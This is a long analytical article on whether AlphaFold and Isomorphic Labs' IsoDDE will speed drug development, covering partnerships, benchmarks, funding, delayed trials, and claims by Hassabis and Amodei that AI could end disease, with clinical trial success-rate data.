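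Medicinal chemists such as Derek Lowe, who writes the drug-industry blog *In the Pipeline*, doubt that more protein structures will speed up drug development much. Projects seldom have to wait for a structure, because chemists can test thousands of compounds on a protein in the laboratory without knowing its shape. The most expensive failures come later, in human trials, and knowing a protein's structure does little to help predict them. If a predicted structure cut a year from the early chemistry of a ten-year project, patients would get the drug after nine years, but it would be no more likely to work.

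Hill and Stein's data offer a partial test. They used ChEMBL, a public database of experiments that measure how molecules act on proteins. Such experiments come early in drug discovery, so they could have increased within a few years if missing structures had been holding chemists back. In the three years after AlphaFold's release, Hill and Stein found no significant increase for the newly predicted proteins relative to those with known structures. The result fits Lowe's view but doesn't settle the matter, because the estimates are imprecise (only 1% of the proteins had any recorded experiment) and drug companies keep much of their testing secret.

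Hill and Stein's preferred explanation is that chemists know too little about what the neglected proteins do. They doubt that structural biologists had already solved the structures of most proteins worth targeting. A US National Institutes of Health programme estimated that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs act on only about 15% of them. A company won't spend years designing a drug for a protein without good evidence that it matters in a disease. Papers on how proteins with newly predicted structures relate to disease increased sharply from about 2023, so some of that evidence may be on its way. If Hill and Stein are right, AlphaFold could still lead to new drugs, but only after biologists have done a good deal of slower work on what these proteins do.

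Other researchers have asked whether predicted structures are accurate enough for designing drugs. Chemists can use a computer to fit millions of molecules into a model of a protein, a method called docking, then buy or make the most promising ones to test. If the model's binding site is slightly wrong, chemists may end up testing the wrong molecules. Early checks of AlphaFold 2's structures using known drugs gave mixed results.

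A harder test of a predicted structure is to use it to choose new molecules and then see whether they bind. Brian Shoichet of the University of California, San Francisco, and his colleagues published such a test in *Science* in 2024. They docked huge libraries of molecules into AlphaFold 2's models of two receptors, sigma-2 and serotonin 2A, and separately into the experimental structures. In tests of the chosen molecules, the predicted structures yielded about as many that bound as the experimental structures did, and those molecules bound about as strongly.

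This is a good answer to the worry about accuracy, at least for those two receptors. It shows that chemists who have a well-understood target but no experimental structure don't always have to wait for one. It doesn't answer Lowe's main point, because a molecule that binds well can still fail in patients. The lack of a structure probably delays some projects, but only those where biologists already have good reason to think the target matters, so AlphaFold will probably benefit medicine much less than one might expect from the number of its predictions.

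It is also too early to expect an approved medicine. Saquinavir took about six years to go from the enzyme's structure to approval, at a time when regulators had sped up their reviews because AIDS was so urgent. A project that began with a prediction from the new database in July 2021 and moved as fast would reach patients in 2027. At the more usual pace of 10 to 15 years, it would reach them between 2031 and 2036.

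## Isomorphic Labs and the attempt to turn predictions into drugs

Alphabet set up Isomorphic Labs in November 2021, a few months after the AlphaFold database opened, to design medicines with AI. If AlphaFold's makers turn it into treatments themselves, they will probably do so through this company. By late November 2026, Isomorphic had four large drug companies as partners and had raised at least $7.7 billion, but it had not announced any human trials.

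### Why Alphabet set up a separate company

In the post that introduced Isomorphic Labs (2021), Hassabis said he wanted to rethink the whole process of drug discovery. He called AlphaFold 2 "an important first proof point" that AI could build predictive models of complex biology, and he used similar words about it three years later, on the day of his Nobel Prize. In mathematics, an isomorphism is a mapping between two things that have the same structure. Hassabis chose the company's name because he suspected that biology and information science might be related in this way.

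Hassabis justified a separate company by saying that drug discovery needed "dedicated focus and resources". It also needed contracts with drug companies, as well as medicinal chemists and biologists, whom an AI laboratory would not normally employ in large numbers. Kahn (2021) reported in *DeepMind spins out new Alphabet company focused on drug discovery* that the new company was for-profit from the start. Hassabis said that he would lead it for an "initial phase" while running DeepMind, and he is still Isomorphic's chief executive.

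### Partners and payments

Isomorphic designs molecules for other drug companies and develops its own drug candidates for cancer and immune diseases. A partner usually pays a fixed upfront sum on signing, milestone payments only if the project reaches agreed points, and royalties only if a drug goes on sale. The Pharma Letter, a trade publication, reports the terms of the first three partnerships. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced the fourth, with MSD (known as Merck in the United States), on 19 November 2026.

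| Partner | Signed | Upfront payment | Milestones | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lilly | January 2024 | $45 million | up to $1.7 billion | small molecules for several targets |
| Novartis | January 2024 | $37.5 million | up to $1.2 billion | small molecules for three targets; up to three more programmes since February 2025 |
| Johnson & Johnson | January 2026 | not disclosed | not disclosed | small molecules, biologics and other types of drug |
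| MSD | November 2026 | amount not disclosed | amount not disclosed | small molecules for one cancer target |

The Lilly and Novartis figures add up to almost $3 billion, but the two upfront payments total $82.5 million, less than 3% of that. Novartis also pays some of the research costs. Isomorphic will receive the full amount only if its drugs succeed at every stage. The MSD agreement, for example, has milestones for research, development, regulatory approval and sales, so a drug that failed in Phase 2 would never earn the approval or sales payments.

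These terms leave most of the later risk with MSD, which will test anything Isomorphic designs for it in the laboratory, in animals and in humans, and will manufacture and sell any resulting drug. Isomorphic can choose to pay part of the development costs in return for higher royalties. MSD has a strong reason to look for new cancer drugs because its immunotherapy Keytruda, which brought in about $25 billion in the first nine months of 2026, will eventually lose its patents, according to *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery* (Robinson, 2026).

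The partnerships show that experienced drug companies think Isomorphic's designs are worth trying. They are weaker evidence that the designs work, because $45 million is a small sum for a company of Lilly's size. Isomorphic pays the full cost of developing its own candidates but keeps whatever they earn.

### What IsoDDE adds to structure prediction

In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs introduced IsoDDE, the set of models it now uses in place of AlphaFold 3. The company wrote that knowing a protein's structure was "not sufficient" for designing drugs on a computer. A chemist also needs to know where on the protein a molecule could attach, how tightly it would bind and which molecule to make.

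Two molecules can bind to the same part of a protein with very different strengths. A drug that binds weakly may need a high dose, which makes side effects more likely. The standard way to calculate binding strength, free-energy perturbation, simulates the physics of changing one molecule into a slightly different one to estimate how much more or less tightly the new one would bind. The simulations are slow and normally start from an experimental structure. According to the company, IsoDDE estimates binding strength more cheaply and without an experimental structure.

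IsoDDE also looks for pockets, the hollows in a protein's surface where a small molecule can attach. Some are "cryptic", meaning they open only when a molecule binds. Isomorphic tested IsoDDE on cereblon, the protein whose open shape AlphaFold 3 failed to predict. Given only the amino acid sequence, IsoDDE identified both the well-known pocket where thalidomide binds and a cryptic one that experimenters had recently found. This is impressive, although Isomorphic's researchers already knew about both pockets when they chose the example.

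IsoDDE's models can also generate new molecules. In principle, this lets chemists work in a loop in which the program generates molecules, estimates how each would bind and discards the poor ones, and the chemists then make the most promising few and test them in the laboratory. Isomorphic's agreement with MSD relies on this ability because Isomorphic has to deliver designs as well as predictions.

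### The benchmarks of February 2026

Isomorphic Labs published results for IsoDDE in a 27-page technical report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026). The main figures below come from Clinical Laboratory International's summary, *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*. Boltz-2 is an open-source model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, FEP+ is a commercial program for free-energy perturbation, and P2Rank is an open-source program for finding pockets.

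| Task | Measure | IsoDDE | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing small molecules in proteins, hardest cases | correct predictions | 50% | AlphaFold 3: 23.3% |
| Attaching antibodies to their targets | highly accurate predictions | 39% | AlphaFold 3: 17%; Boltz-2: 2% |
| Binding strength, four proteins | correlation with experiment | 0.85 | FEP+: 0.78 |
| Binding strength, broader set | correlation with experiment | 0.73 | FEP+: 0.72 |
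| Finding pockets | score from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | P2Rank: 0.51 |
| Finding cryptic pockets | score from 0 to 1 | 0.17 | P2Rank: 0.10 |

The result for small molecules matters most, because it addresses AlphaFold 3's weakness with molecules unlike those in its training data. Outside researchers built a benchmark, Runs N' Poses, to test this weakness. On its hardest cases, IsoDDE more than doubled AlphaFold 3's success rate but still got half wrong.

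The company's claim to have beaten physics-based methods on binding strength is less secure. Phan notes in *Deep Learning for Protein-Ligand Binding* that the benchmark on which FEP+ has a correlation of 0.78 covers only four proteins. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in the measurements that a method accounts for, which on those four proteins is about 72% for IsoDDE and 61% for FEP+. On the broader set, the figures are 53% and 52%, practically a tie. Matching FEP+ would still be valuable if IsoDDE is much faster and needs no experimental structure.

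IsoDDE also scored 0.75 on binding-strength problems from CASP16, the 2024 edition of the contest that AlphaFold 2 won in 2020. The next best method scored 0.65. But the best team in the contest itself scored only 0.54, so IsoDDE's result must come from a later test, which was not blind like the trial that made AlphaFold 2's success so convincing.

The published results test IsoDDE's predictions, and none of the tasks in the report measures how good its generated molecules are. The company says it described only some of the engine's abilities, and it may have good results that it hasn't published.

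Isomorphic produced all of these figures by running its own model, though outsiders designed several of the tests. The Pharma Letter points out that nobody has independently replicated the results. Deep Origin (2026), a rival, congratulated Isomorphic on "catching up" and said it had already shown the same performance at placing small molecules in August 2025. Deep Origin's claim about its own product also needs independent testing.

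### A closed model after a free database

Several scientists outside the company were still impressed. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, who is building open versions of AlphaFold, called IsoDDE "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4" in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, but added that "we know nothing of the details".

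Without the details, scientists cannot tell where the improvement came from. Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals noted that Isomorphic had tried to get access to drug companies' private structures, which might explain part of it. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubts that private data were essential, because his team is still making gains with public data. Max Jaderberg, Isomorphic's president, credits a combination of computing power, data and algorithms, and says the company has no plans to reveal more. In its work with partners, the company also uses versions of IsoDDE trained on different data, so even a perfect check of the published results would not cover every model it uses to design drugs.

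DeepMind and Isomorphic have restricted access more tightly as their models have become more useful for making drugs. Other drug companies may use AlphaFold 2 but not AlphaFold 3, and outside Isomorphic, only its partners can use IsoDDE. This fits Hassabis's view that companies should share basic science and make their money from drugs. But he also felt he owed other scientists something for the public data behind AlphaFold. Isomorphic trains its models partly on public data too, so the same reasoning would favour giving something back from IsoDDE.

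Testing a drug in people is very expensive, and nobody will pay for it without a prospect of profit. Isomorphic can give this as a reason for secrecy, but patents on the drugs already protect much of that profit. Secrecy mainly stops other companies from designing competing drugs with the same model. This gives Isomorphic's investors a better return, while patients might do better if more companies had the model. But patients would certainly have lost something from openness if Isomorphic could not have raised the money to build IsoDDE without keeping it secret. It is hard to judge from outside whether the funding depended on secrecy.

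### Record funding and postponed trials

Isomorphic took no outside investment until 2025. It then raised money much faster than it moved towards patients.

| Date | Money raised | What the company said about human trials |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $600 million (March) | drugs in trials by the end of 2025 |
| January 2026 | none | first trials by the end of 2026 |
| May 2026 | $2.1 billion | programmes moving "towards the clinic" |
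| November 2026 | $5 billion | no new date; more to announce in 2027 |

CNA reported the change of date in January, when Hassabis spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The May wording comes from the Isomorphic Labs (2026) announcement, which also quoted him as saying "we have shown our approach is fundamentally sound". At that time the company had no results from human trials. It may have had good laboratory evidence that IsoDDE designs molecules that bind well, but it was still unknown whether the approach could produce medicines.

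The $5 billion round on 17 November was the largest private fundraising in biotechnology history, according to BioSpace's *Isomorphic Labs breaks biotech VC fundraising record with $5B series C*. Altos Labs set the previous record of $3 billion in 2022. The investment firms Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the round, and Isomorphic's parent company, Alphabet, invested again. Isomorphic did not disclose its valuation, but Bloomberg had earlier reported that it would be about $50 billion (Dina, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks*).

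In its statement that day, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported "positive preclinical results" from its own cancer and immunology programmes and from its work with partners. It gave no figures and named no drug candidate. Hassabis said the money would help with "driving our first therapeutic programs towards clinical trials", which means no trials had started. He would not give Bloomberg a new date, but said the company's submissions to regulators were on track and it had more than 20 programmes under way.

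It is unclear how close the first trial is. The Pharma Letter says that several candidates are in "IND-enabling studies", the safety tests required before a company asks the US regulator for permission to try a drug in people. But the Bloomberg interview in NDTV's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs Raises $5 Billion In Sequoia-Led Funding Round* says the first cancer programme was only "near preclinical studies". Both accounts could be right if other programmes are further ahead, or one of the publications may have used the terms loosely. If Bloomberg's wording is right, the cancer programme will almost certainly not reach a trial by the end of 2026, because these safety tests usually take many months.

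Some websites wrongly say that the trials have already begun. IntuitionLabs' *Isomorphic Labs & AlphaFold* describes the company as "advancing its first-in-human clinical trials" in 2025 and 2026, but its evidence is a remark by Colin Murdoch, then Isomorphic's president, that the company was "getting very close". Other pages credit Isomorphic with a compound called ISM8969, which appears to belong to Insilico Medicine, a different AI drug company, whose code names begin with "ISM".

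The delay is not strong evidence against Isomorphic's method, because a company can easily take five years or more to go from a new idea to a first trial, and a careful one will drop a candidate that looks unsafe even if that means missing a date. But Isomorphic sells its approach partly on speed, and it set both dates itself. The missed date is a reason to treat its other forecasts with caution, including Hassabis's aim of a platform that can "do hundreds of drugs a year", when the US regulator usually approves about 50 new drugs a year from all companies.

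Konstantine Buhler, a partner at Sequoia, told Bloomberg he was confident Isomorphic would reach clinical trials because it had found scaling laws for its models. Scaling laws are regular relationships that let a developer forecast how much a model will improve with more computing power and data. Investors can use them to estimate how much Isomorphic's predictions will improve with more funding, but not how often a drug based on better predictions will help a patient, because Isomorphic has no patient data linking the two.

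### AI-designed drugs that have reached patients

Other companies' drugs give some idea of what to expect. Insilico Medicine developed rentosertib to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually gets worse. The company used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to generate the molecule, so rentosertib tests AI more fully than a drug for a known target would.

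In 2025, Insilico's researchers and their clinical colleagues published a Phase 2a trial, an early and small form of Phase 2, in *Nature Medicine*. They randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or to one of three rentosertib dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what. The trial mainly tested safety. Twelve of the 17 patients on placebo had side effects or other medical problems, as did 13 to 15 of the 18 in each rentosertib group. Some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

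The researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. This volume rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the group on the highest single daily dose and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group. The result is encouraging for a disease in which slowing the decline is usually considered a success. But each group was small, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (10.9 to 185.9 ml for the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo). Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that develops over years. According to NDTV, an AI-discovered drug from Insilico, presumably rentosertib, was in a late-stage trial in China by November 2026.

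Early signs of this kind can disappear. Recursion, an American company, used AI to identify an existing compound, REC-994, as a possible treatment for a disease of the brain's blood vessels. In a small Phase 2 trial, brain scans seemed to show some benefit at the highest dose. Recursion followed the patients for longer, found that the apparent benefit did not last, and dropped the drug in 2025.

Madura Jayatunga of the Boston Consulting Group and his colleagues looked for a wider pattern in *Drug Discovery Today* in 2024. They counted molecules from AI-focused companies that had finished a phase of human trials by the end of 2023:

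| Phase | Finished | Succeeded | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 24 | 21 | 88% | about 68 to 97% |
| Phase 2 | 10 | 4 | 40% | about 12 to 74% |

The Phase 1 success rate is well above the industry norm, which suggests that AI helps chemists design molecules that the body tolerates. The Phase 2 rate is about normal. This pattern would fit AI having improved the chemistry without making companies much better at choosing targets, but ten drugs are too few to be sure. The count also includes both new molecules and old compounds repurposed using AI, and companies may have put their safest projects into trials first.

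No regulator had approved an AI-designed drug by November 2026, according to the Bloomberg interview.

### What would count as evidence for Isomorphic's method

Isomorphic's first dose in a human volunteer will show only that a regulator found the laboratory and animal data good enough to proceed. Drugs designed without AI regularly reach this point. Success in Phase 1 would be slightly stronger evidence, but on the figures above, most drugs from AI companies already pass Phase 1.

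Phase 2 will be far more informative, because that is when a drug has to start helping patients. Dubach, writing on a personal blog, calls it "plausible but unproven" that IsoDDE's better models of how proteins change shape could eventually raise success rates at this stage. One success would not settle the question, because each drug would have about a 40% chance of passing even if Isomorphic's drugs were no better than those in Jayatunga's count. At that rate, three out of three would pass by luck about 6% of the time, and seven or more out of ten about 5% of the time. The larger result would be better evidence because it would come from more separate projects.

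The choice of target also affects what a success would show. If other companies' drugs had already shown that the target was important, Isomorphic's success would mostly reflect its chemistry, which would be valuable if earlier chemists had failed to find a usable molecule. Success with a new target would also suggest that the company understands the disease. Milestone payments could provide some evidence earlier, because Isomorphic's partners pay them when a project meets agreed conditions, but those conditions often concern laboratory progress rather than benefits to patients.

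Isomorphic could get a fair test of its design work much sooner. An outside laboratory could choose several protein targets, ask Isomorphic, the Boltz team and a group of experienced chemists to submit molecules for each, and measure how well the molecules bind without knowing who designed them. Isomorphic would not have to reveal how IsoDDE works. CASP's assessors judged AlphaFold 2 in much the same way.

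## What Hassabis has claimed about ending disease

The Isomorphic Labs website opens with the words "Solve all disease", though the company has yet to announce a human trial. In April 2025, Hassabis suggested on American television that AI might end disease within about ten years. Many news outlets reported this as a ten-year forecast, but he was more hesitant than that, and he has since mostly described ending disease as a goal without giving a date.

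### The *60 Minutes* interview

Hassabis discussed drug design with the correspondent Scott Pelley in an interview that CBS broadcast on *60 Minutes* on 20 April 2025. He said it takes "10 years and billions of dollars to design just one drug" (CBS News, *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*), and that AI could perhaps cut the time to months or even weeks. He added, "I think one day maybe we can cure all disease" (VentureBeat, 2025).

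Pelley asked Hassabis whether he meant the end of disease. "I think that's within reach," Hassabis replied. "Maybe within the next decade or so, I don't see why not." Business Today's *AI could eradicate all disease in just 10 years* (2025) quotes the full answer.

Hassabis first said "one day maybe" and mentioned a decade only when Pelley pressed him. Pelley also introduced the word "end". Hassabis had said "cure", which means something different, but he accepted "end" without defining it.

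He may have meant that disease could end within a decade, or only that its end could come within reach by then. CBS News paraphrased his answer in the second way, but the first reading is more natural because he had just said that the end of disease was already within reach.

"I don't see why not" means that Hassabis knew of nothing that ruled it out. He didn't say that it was likely. "Maybe" could mean a 10% or a 60% chance, and he gave no number.

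In the same interview he predicted AGI in five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. If it took ten years, AGI would arrive just as the decade he gave for ending disease ran out. Either he was counting on AGI to arrive early, or he expected AI systems short of AGI to do most of that work.

### How the press reported it

CBS was fairly careful. Its headline, which survives in a repost, Lifeboat Foundation's *Artificial intelligence could end disease, lead to “radical abundance”*, has "could" and no date. Other outlets made the claim stronger in several ways:

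- Business Today kept "could" but put "just 10 years" in its headline, which drops both "maybe" and "or so". It also changed "cure" to "eradicate".
- ETV Bharat's *AI Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years* printed Hassabis's own post about the interview, in which he wrote "perhaps one day", under a headline with a ten-year date.
- Fanatical Futurist (2025) quoted him accurately but told readers that, according to him, AI "will be the end of all diseases".
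- Bizz Buzz changed the quotation itself. In its version he says "most likely in the next ten years or so", which would mean that he thought it more probable than not.
- Xony's *Demis Hassabis on Healthcare*, an anonymous collection of quotations, joined his two answers into one, so that he seems to offer the decade without any prompting.

The change from "could" to "will" matters most to anyone who wants to check the claim later. If diseases are still common in 2036, the claim that AI *will* end them by 2035 was wrong, but someone who said only that AI *could* do so can reply that governments, companies or bad luck got in the way.

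### What he has said since

| Date | Occasion | What Hassabis said | Period given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April 2025 | *60 Minutes* | "one day maybe"; when pressed, "Maybe within the next decade or so" | about 10 years |
| 22 April 2025 | post on X | "perhaps one day even solve all disease" | none |
| May 2026 | Isomorphic's $2.1 billion funding round | "our mission to solve all disease" | none |
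| May 2026 | keynote at Google I/O, the company's developer conference | "the goal of one day solving all disease" | none |
| August 2026 | post on X about his new role | "to help cure disease" | none |

The 22 April post comes from ETV Bharat, the funding-round wording comes from an Isomorphic Labs press release, and the last row comes from Hassabis (2026). He left out "all", though one missing word in a short post may not mean much. When Isomorphic raised money again in November, he talked about its first trials.

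His goal has therefore stayed much the same, but his prepared statements no longer give a date. A company can have a mission to "solve all disease" without predicting when it will succeed, or even that it will, although the phrase sounds bolder than "maybe". "Solve" is also vaguer than "cure". It comes from DeepMind's founding slogan and has no settled meaning in medicine, so a biologist could call a disease solved once she understood its cause, years before any patient got better.

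His more recent timelines seem to be longer. In an interview with the YouTube channel Two Minute Papers, some time after *60 Minutes*, he spoke of a large improvement in human health over the next 10 to 20 years, according to Summify's *DeepMind’s Insane AI Breakthroughs With CEO Demis Hassabis*, a machine-written summary that may not give his exact figure. Xony also has him hoping for "a real crack at solving all disease" in 10 to 15 years, but gives no date or source. In his Fortune interview of February 2026, he applied the same 10 to 15 years to a golden era of discovery in general.

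Hassabis hasn't withdrawn the original ten-year timeline either. The day after the I/O keynote, an interviewer reminded him that he had been "really vocal" about the possibility of curing all disease in ten years, and asked whether the commercial success of chatbots was getting in the way. He replied that chatbots paid for the science and produced technology that scientists could use, but he didn't address the ten-year timeline. The exchange is in Nickson (2026), *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything*, whose published description presents the possibility as a belief that AI "will help cure every disease on Earth within a decade".

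The keynote itself gave no date, but it still worried Song (2026). In *‘Solve all diseases,’ you say?*, her health technology column for The Verge, she thought researchers in the audience would have understood Hassabis to mean faster medical discoveries, while most other people would have taken him to mean that Gemini was about to cure everything. She guessed that such a goal would take at least 20 years.

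Hassabis's rival Dario Amodei has made a weaker claim over a shorter period. In September 2026 he predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). There are thousands of known diseases, so Amodei could be right even if hundreds remained incurable, while a single incurable disease would make Hassabis's claim about "all" diseases false.

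### Designing a drug and having a medicine

Hassabis told Pelley that designing a drug takes ten years and billions of dollars, but elsewhere he has used those figures for the whole process of developing an approved medicine. He added that AI might reduce "that" to weeks, which a viewer could easily take to mean that new medicines would soon take weeks to develop. VentureBeat interpreted it that way, writing that drug development could shrink "from a decade to just weeks".

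Hassabis was clearer with Nickson, saying that nobody should simply trust a model's answer about a drug because researchers would still have to test it in the laboratory and in clinical trials. But he also said that searching for the right molecule was what "takes all the time, and a lot of the cost". That is too strong, since the trials alone usually take several years. Nickson then overstated how long validation takes, telling his viewers that if it still takes ten years, a cure is still ten years away. The usual ten years already include the search.

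Suppose a ten-year project spends four years finding and refining a molecule and six years testing it in animals and people. If AI cuts the first part to four weeks, patients get the drug almost four years sooner. That would be a great achievement, but the whole project would still take a little over six years rather than weeks.

Hassabis thinks that AI could shorten the trials as well. In Summify's account of the Two Minute Papers interview, he suggests that it could help doctors choose the patients most likely to benefit and predict the right dose. Both might make a trial smaller or less likely to fail, but researchers would still have to wait to see what happens to the patients, which can take years for a slow disease.

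### Five meanings of "end all disease"

People who talk about ending a disease may have any of these things in mind:

| Meaning | When it would be true | An existing example |
|---|---|---|
| A drug design | a computer has produced a molecule worth testing | rentosertib for pulmonary fibrosis |
| An approved treatment | a regulator has accepted that something helps patients, even if they need it for life | insulin for type 1 diabetes |
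| A cure | the patient no longer has the disease and can stop treatment | antiviral pills for hepatitis C |
| Prevention | people who would have become ill do not | the measles vaccine |
| Eradication | nobody anywhere has the disease, and it stays away after prevention stops | smallpox |

The first three are roughly in order of difficulty, but the last two do not depend on having a cure. Smallpox is the only human disease ever eradicated. Health workers did it by vaccinating people and tracing the contacts of the sick, and the World Health Organization declared the disease gone in 1980. The first drug to treat it was not approved until 2018. Doctors have been able to cure most cases of tuberculosis with antibiotics since the 1950s, yet it still kills more than a million people a year, many of them poor people who receive the drugs late or not at all.

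Summify reports that, in the same interview, Hassabis explained why he says "all" instead of "many". He wants to build models for the other steps of drug discovery, such as predicting how tightly a molecule binds, how the body absorbs it and whether it is toxic. Each would be about as good in its area as AlphaFold, and together they would form an engine that researchers could apply to almost any disease. He compares this with AlphaFold, which could predict 200 million structures once it was accurate enough.

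The comparison works well for drug designs, because an engine that had produced a thousand of them could produce the next one with little extra work. It works less well for treatments and cures, because each new drug needs its own trials, whereas each new AlphaFold prediction took only some computing time. The engine would also need a good target for each disease, and biologists often lack one.

### Hard cases

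Spinal muscular atrophy is a rare genetic disorder in which a faulty gene causes the nerve cells that control the muscles to die. Regulators have approved treatments since 2016, and babies who receive them soon after birth often learn to walk. But the treatments cannot bring dead nerve cells back, so they may only partly help a child whose doctors find the disease late, and that child may remain severely disabled. Many other genetic disorders affect too few people for an ordinary Phase 3 trial. Eradicating such disorders is hardly possible, because healthy parents can carry a faulty gene without knowing it and new mutations keep appearing.

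Influenza changes so fast that manufacturers update the vaccine every year. It also lives in wild birds, so it could return even if every human case disappeared. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, so a curable disease can become incurable. New infections also appear. Covid-19 was unknown in 2018, so any claim about ending "all disease" needs a cutoff date for which diseases count.

Almost every common cancer already has at least one approved treatment, yet cancer still kills nearly ten million people a year. So "an approved treatment for every disease" is a much weaker promise than it sounds. Doctors cure most men with testicular cancer but very few people with advanced pancreatic cancer. Some cancers begin with chance errors when cells copy their DNA, so even perfect habits and vaccines would not prevent them all.

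Few people would call a severed spinal cord a disease, so Hassabis can fairly leave such injuries out of his claim about ending disease. A drug that regrew the nerves would be a major advance, but no drug will prevent car crashes, so people would still need hospitals for injuries even if disease ended.

Drug regulators do not treat ageing as a disease, but it is the biggest risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, heart failure and most cancers. If "all disease" excludes ageing, medicine has to end these illnesses one by one while people's bodies keep ageing. If it includes ageing, Hassabis was talking about ending most natural deaths, a far bigger claim than he made to Pelley. Nickson's introduction names Alzheimer's and Parkinson's among the diseases Hassabis hopes to cure, so "all disease" has to include at least the illnesses of old age.

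### Three versions of the claim

People can more easily judge how likely a claim is if it has a fixed date and no "maybe". These three claims take the end of 2035 as the end of "the next decade or so". They cover diseases known in April 2025, but not injuries or ageing itself. None requires eradicating a disease, because Hassabis said "cure".

1. By the end of 2035, researchers using AI can design a drug candidate worth testing in people, within months, for almost any disease with a known target. This is closest to the engine that Hassabis describes.
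2. By the end of 2035, regulators have approved a treatment for almost every disease that stops it getting worse or gives most patients a nearly normal life. This would require successful trials for thousands of diseases that now have no good treatment.
3. By the end of 2035, doctors can cure or prevent every disease, including all cancers, every rare genetic disorder and the illnesses of old age. This is what Hassabis called "within reach" in April 2025, if one takes his words literally.

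## Whether AI could end all disease within a decade

By the end of 2035, AI may well let chemists design a good drug candidate within months for most diseases with a known target. That is close to the mildest of the three versions of Hassabis's claim. Approved treatments for almost every disease by then are very unlikely, and cures for every disease are close to impossible. Drugs spend most of their development in human trials and usually fail there, and more than ten thousand diseases have no approved treatment. Among optimists, Dario Amodei has made the fullest case that AI could change much of this.

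### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei describes "powerful AI", a system more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies. It would do a biologist's whole job, from choosing the question to directing people and robots in the laboratory. He observes that a tiny number of researchers made many of biology's big discoveries, often several each, which suggests that skill mattered more than luck. If so, adding much more skill should speed up discovery. He thinks powerful AI could make discoveries at least ten times as frequent and fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, a period he calls the "compressed 21st century".

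Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a biology publisher's response to Amodei's essay, lists the results he imagines, including preventing and treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers. Amodei could imagine a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but not a hundred years of progress in one, because experiments on living things take time however clever the experimenter is.

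AI agents already do some of the work he describes. In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, reported that its system Robin had read the literature on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and proposed treating it with ripasudil, a glaucoma drug. People ran the experiments Robin suggested, and Robin analysed the results. The drug had the desired effect on cells in a dish. A thousand such systems could work on a thousand diseases at once, but people would still have to test each proposed treatment in patients.

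Amodei's answer is that trials are slow largely because most new drugs work only slightly better than a placebo or the existing treatment, and researchers need many patients to measure a small difference. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for the number needed in each half of a trial:

patients per group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect size)²

A drug's effect size is its average benefit divided by the spread between patients (the standard deviation). A trial needs about 400 patients in each group to detect an effect size of 0.2, but only 25 to detect one of 0.8. If AI designed drugs that worked four times as well, trials could be one-sixteenth the size. Amodei points to the Covid-19 vaccines, which worked very well and reached the public within a year.

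Unlike Hassabis's forecast, Amodei's period of 5 to 10 years begins "after powerful AI is developed". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that powerful AI could be only a year or two away, or considerably further. If it arrived in 2027, the period would end between 2032 and 2037. In September 2026 he predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years, which leaves almost no time for powerful AI to arrive first.

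Even a century of normal progress might not end disease. Between 1900 and 2000, doctors gained antibiotics, insulin and most of today's vaccines, yet they eradicated only smallpox. Many people could still be ill in 2035 even if Amodei's forecast came true in full.

### How long trials take and how often drugs pass

A drug's overall chance of approval is the product of its chances of passing each of the three trial phases and the regulator's review. The table compares figures from *Clinical Development Success Rates 2006-2015* (2016), by BIO, the biotechnology industry's main trade association, with more recent ones from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*. The durations come from BIO's 2021 edition, which covered 2011 to 2020.

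| Stage | Passed, 2006–2015 | Passed, 2014–2023 | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 63.2% | 47% | 2.3 years |
| Phase 2 | 30.7% | 28% | 3.6 years |
| Phase 3 | 58.1% | 55% | 3.3 years |
| Regulator's review | 85.3% | 92% | 1.3 years |
| All four stages | 9.6% | 6.7% | 10.5 years |

For the later period, the product is 0.47 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92 = 0.067, or about one drug in fifteen. The figure was about 8% in BIO's 2021 edition, so the chances seem to have been getting worse.

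Other methods give higher figures. The IQVIA Institute's *Global Biopharma R&D Boasts Increased Funding, Productivity and Product Launches in 2023* reported a success rate of 10.8%, based only on trial phases that ended that year. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) compared the number of drugs that large companies put into trials with the number the US regulator approved, and found a rate of about 14%. Large companies may choose their drugs better or have more money to finish testing them. Not every failure in these figures means that the drug didn't work, because companies sometimes stop developing a drug for commercial reasons.

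Drugs for some of the diseases people most want to end are the least likely to be approved. BIO found that 26.1% of drugs for blood disorders went from Phase 1 to approval, compared with 8.4% in neurology, 6.2% in psychiatry and 5.1% in cancer.

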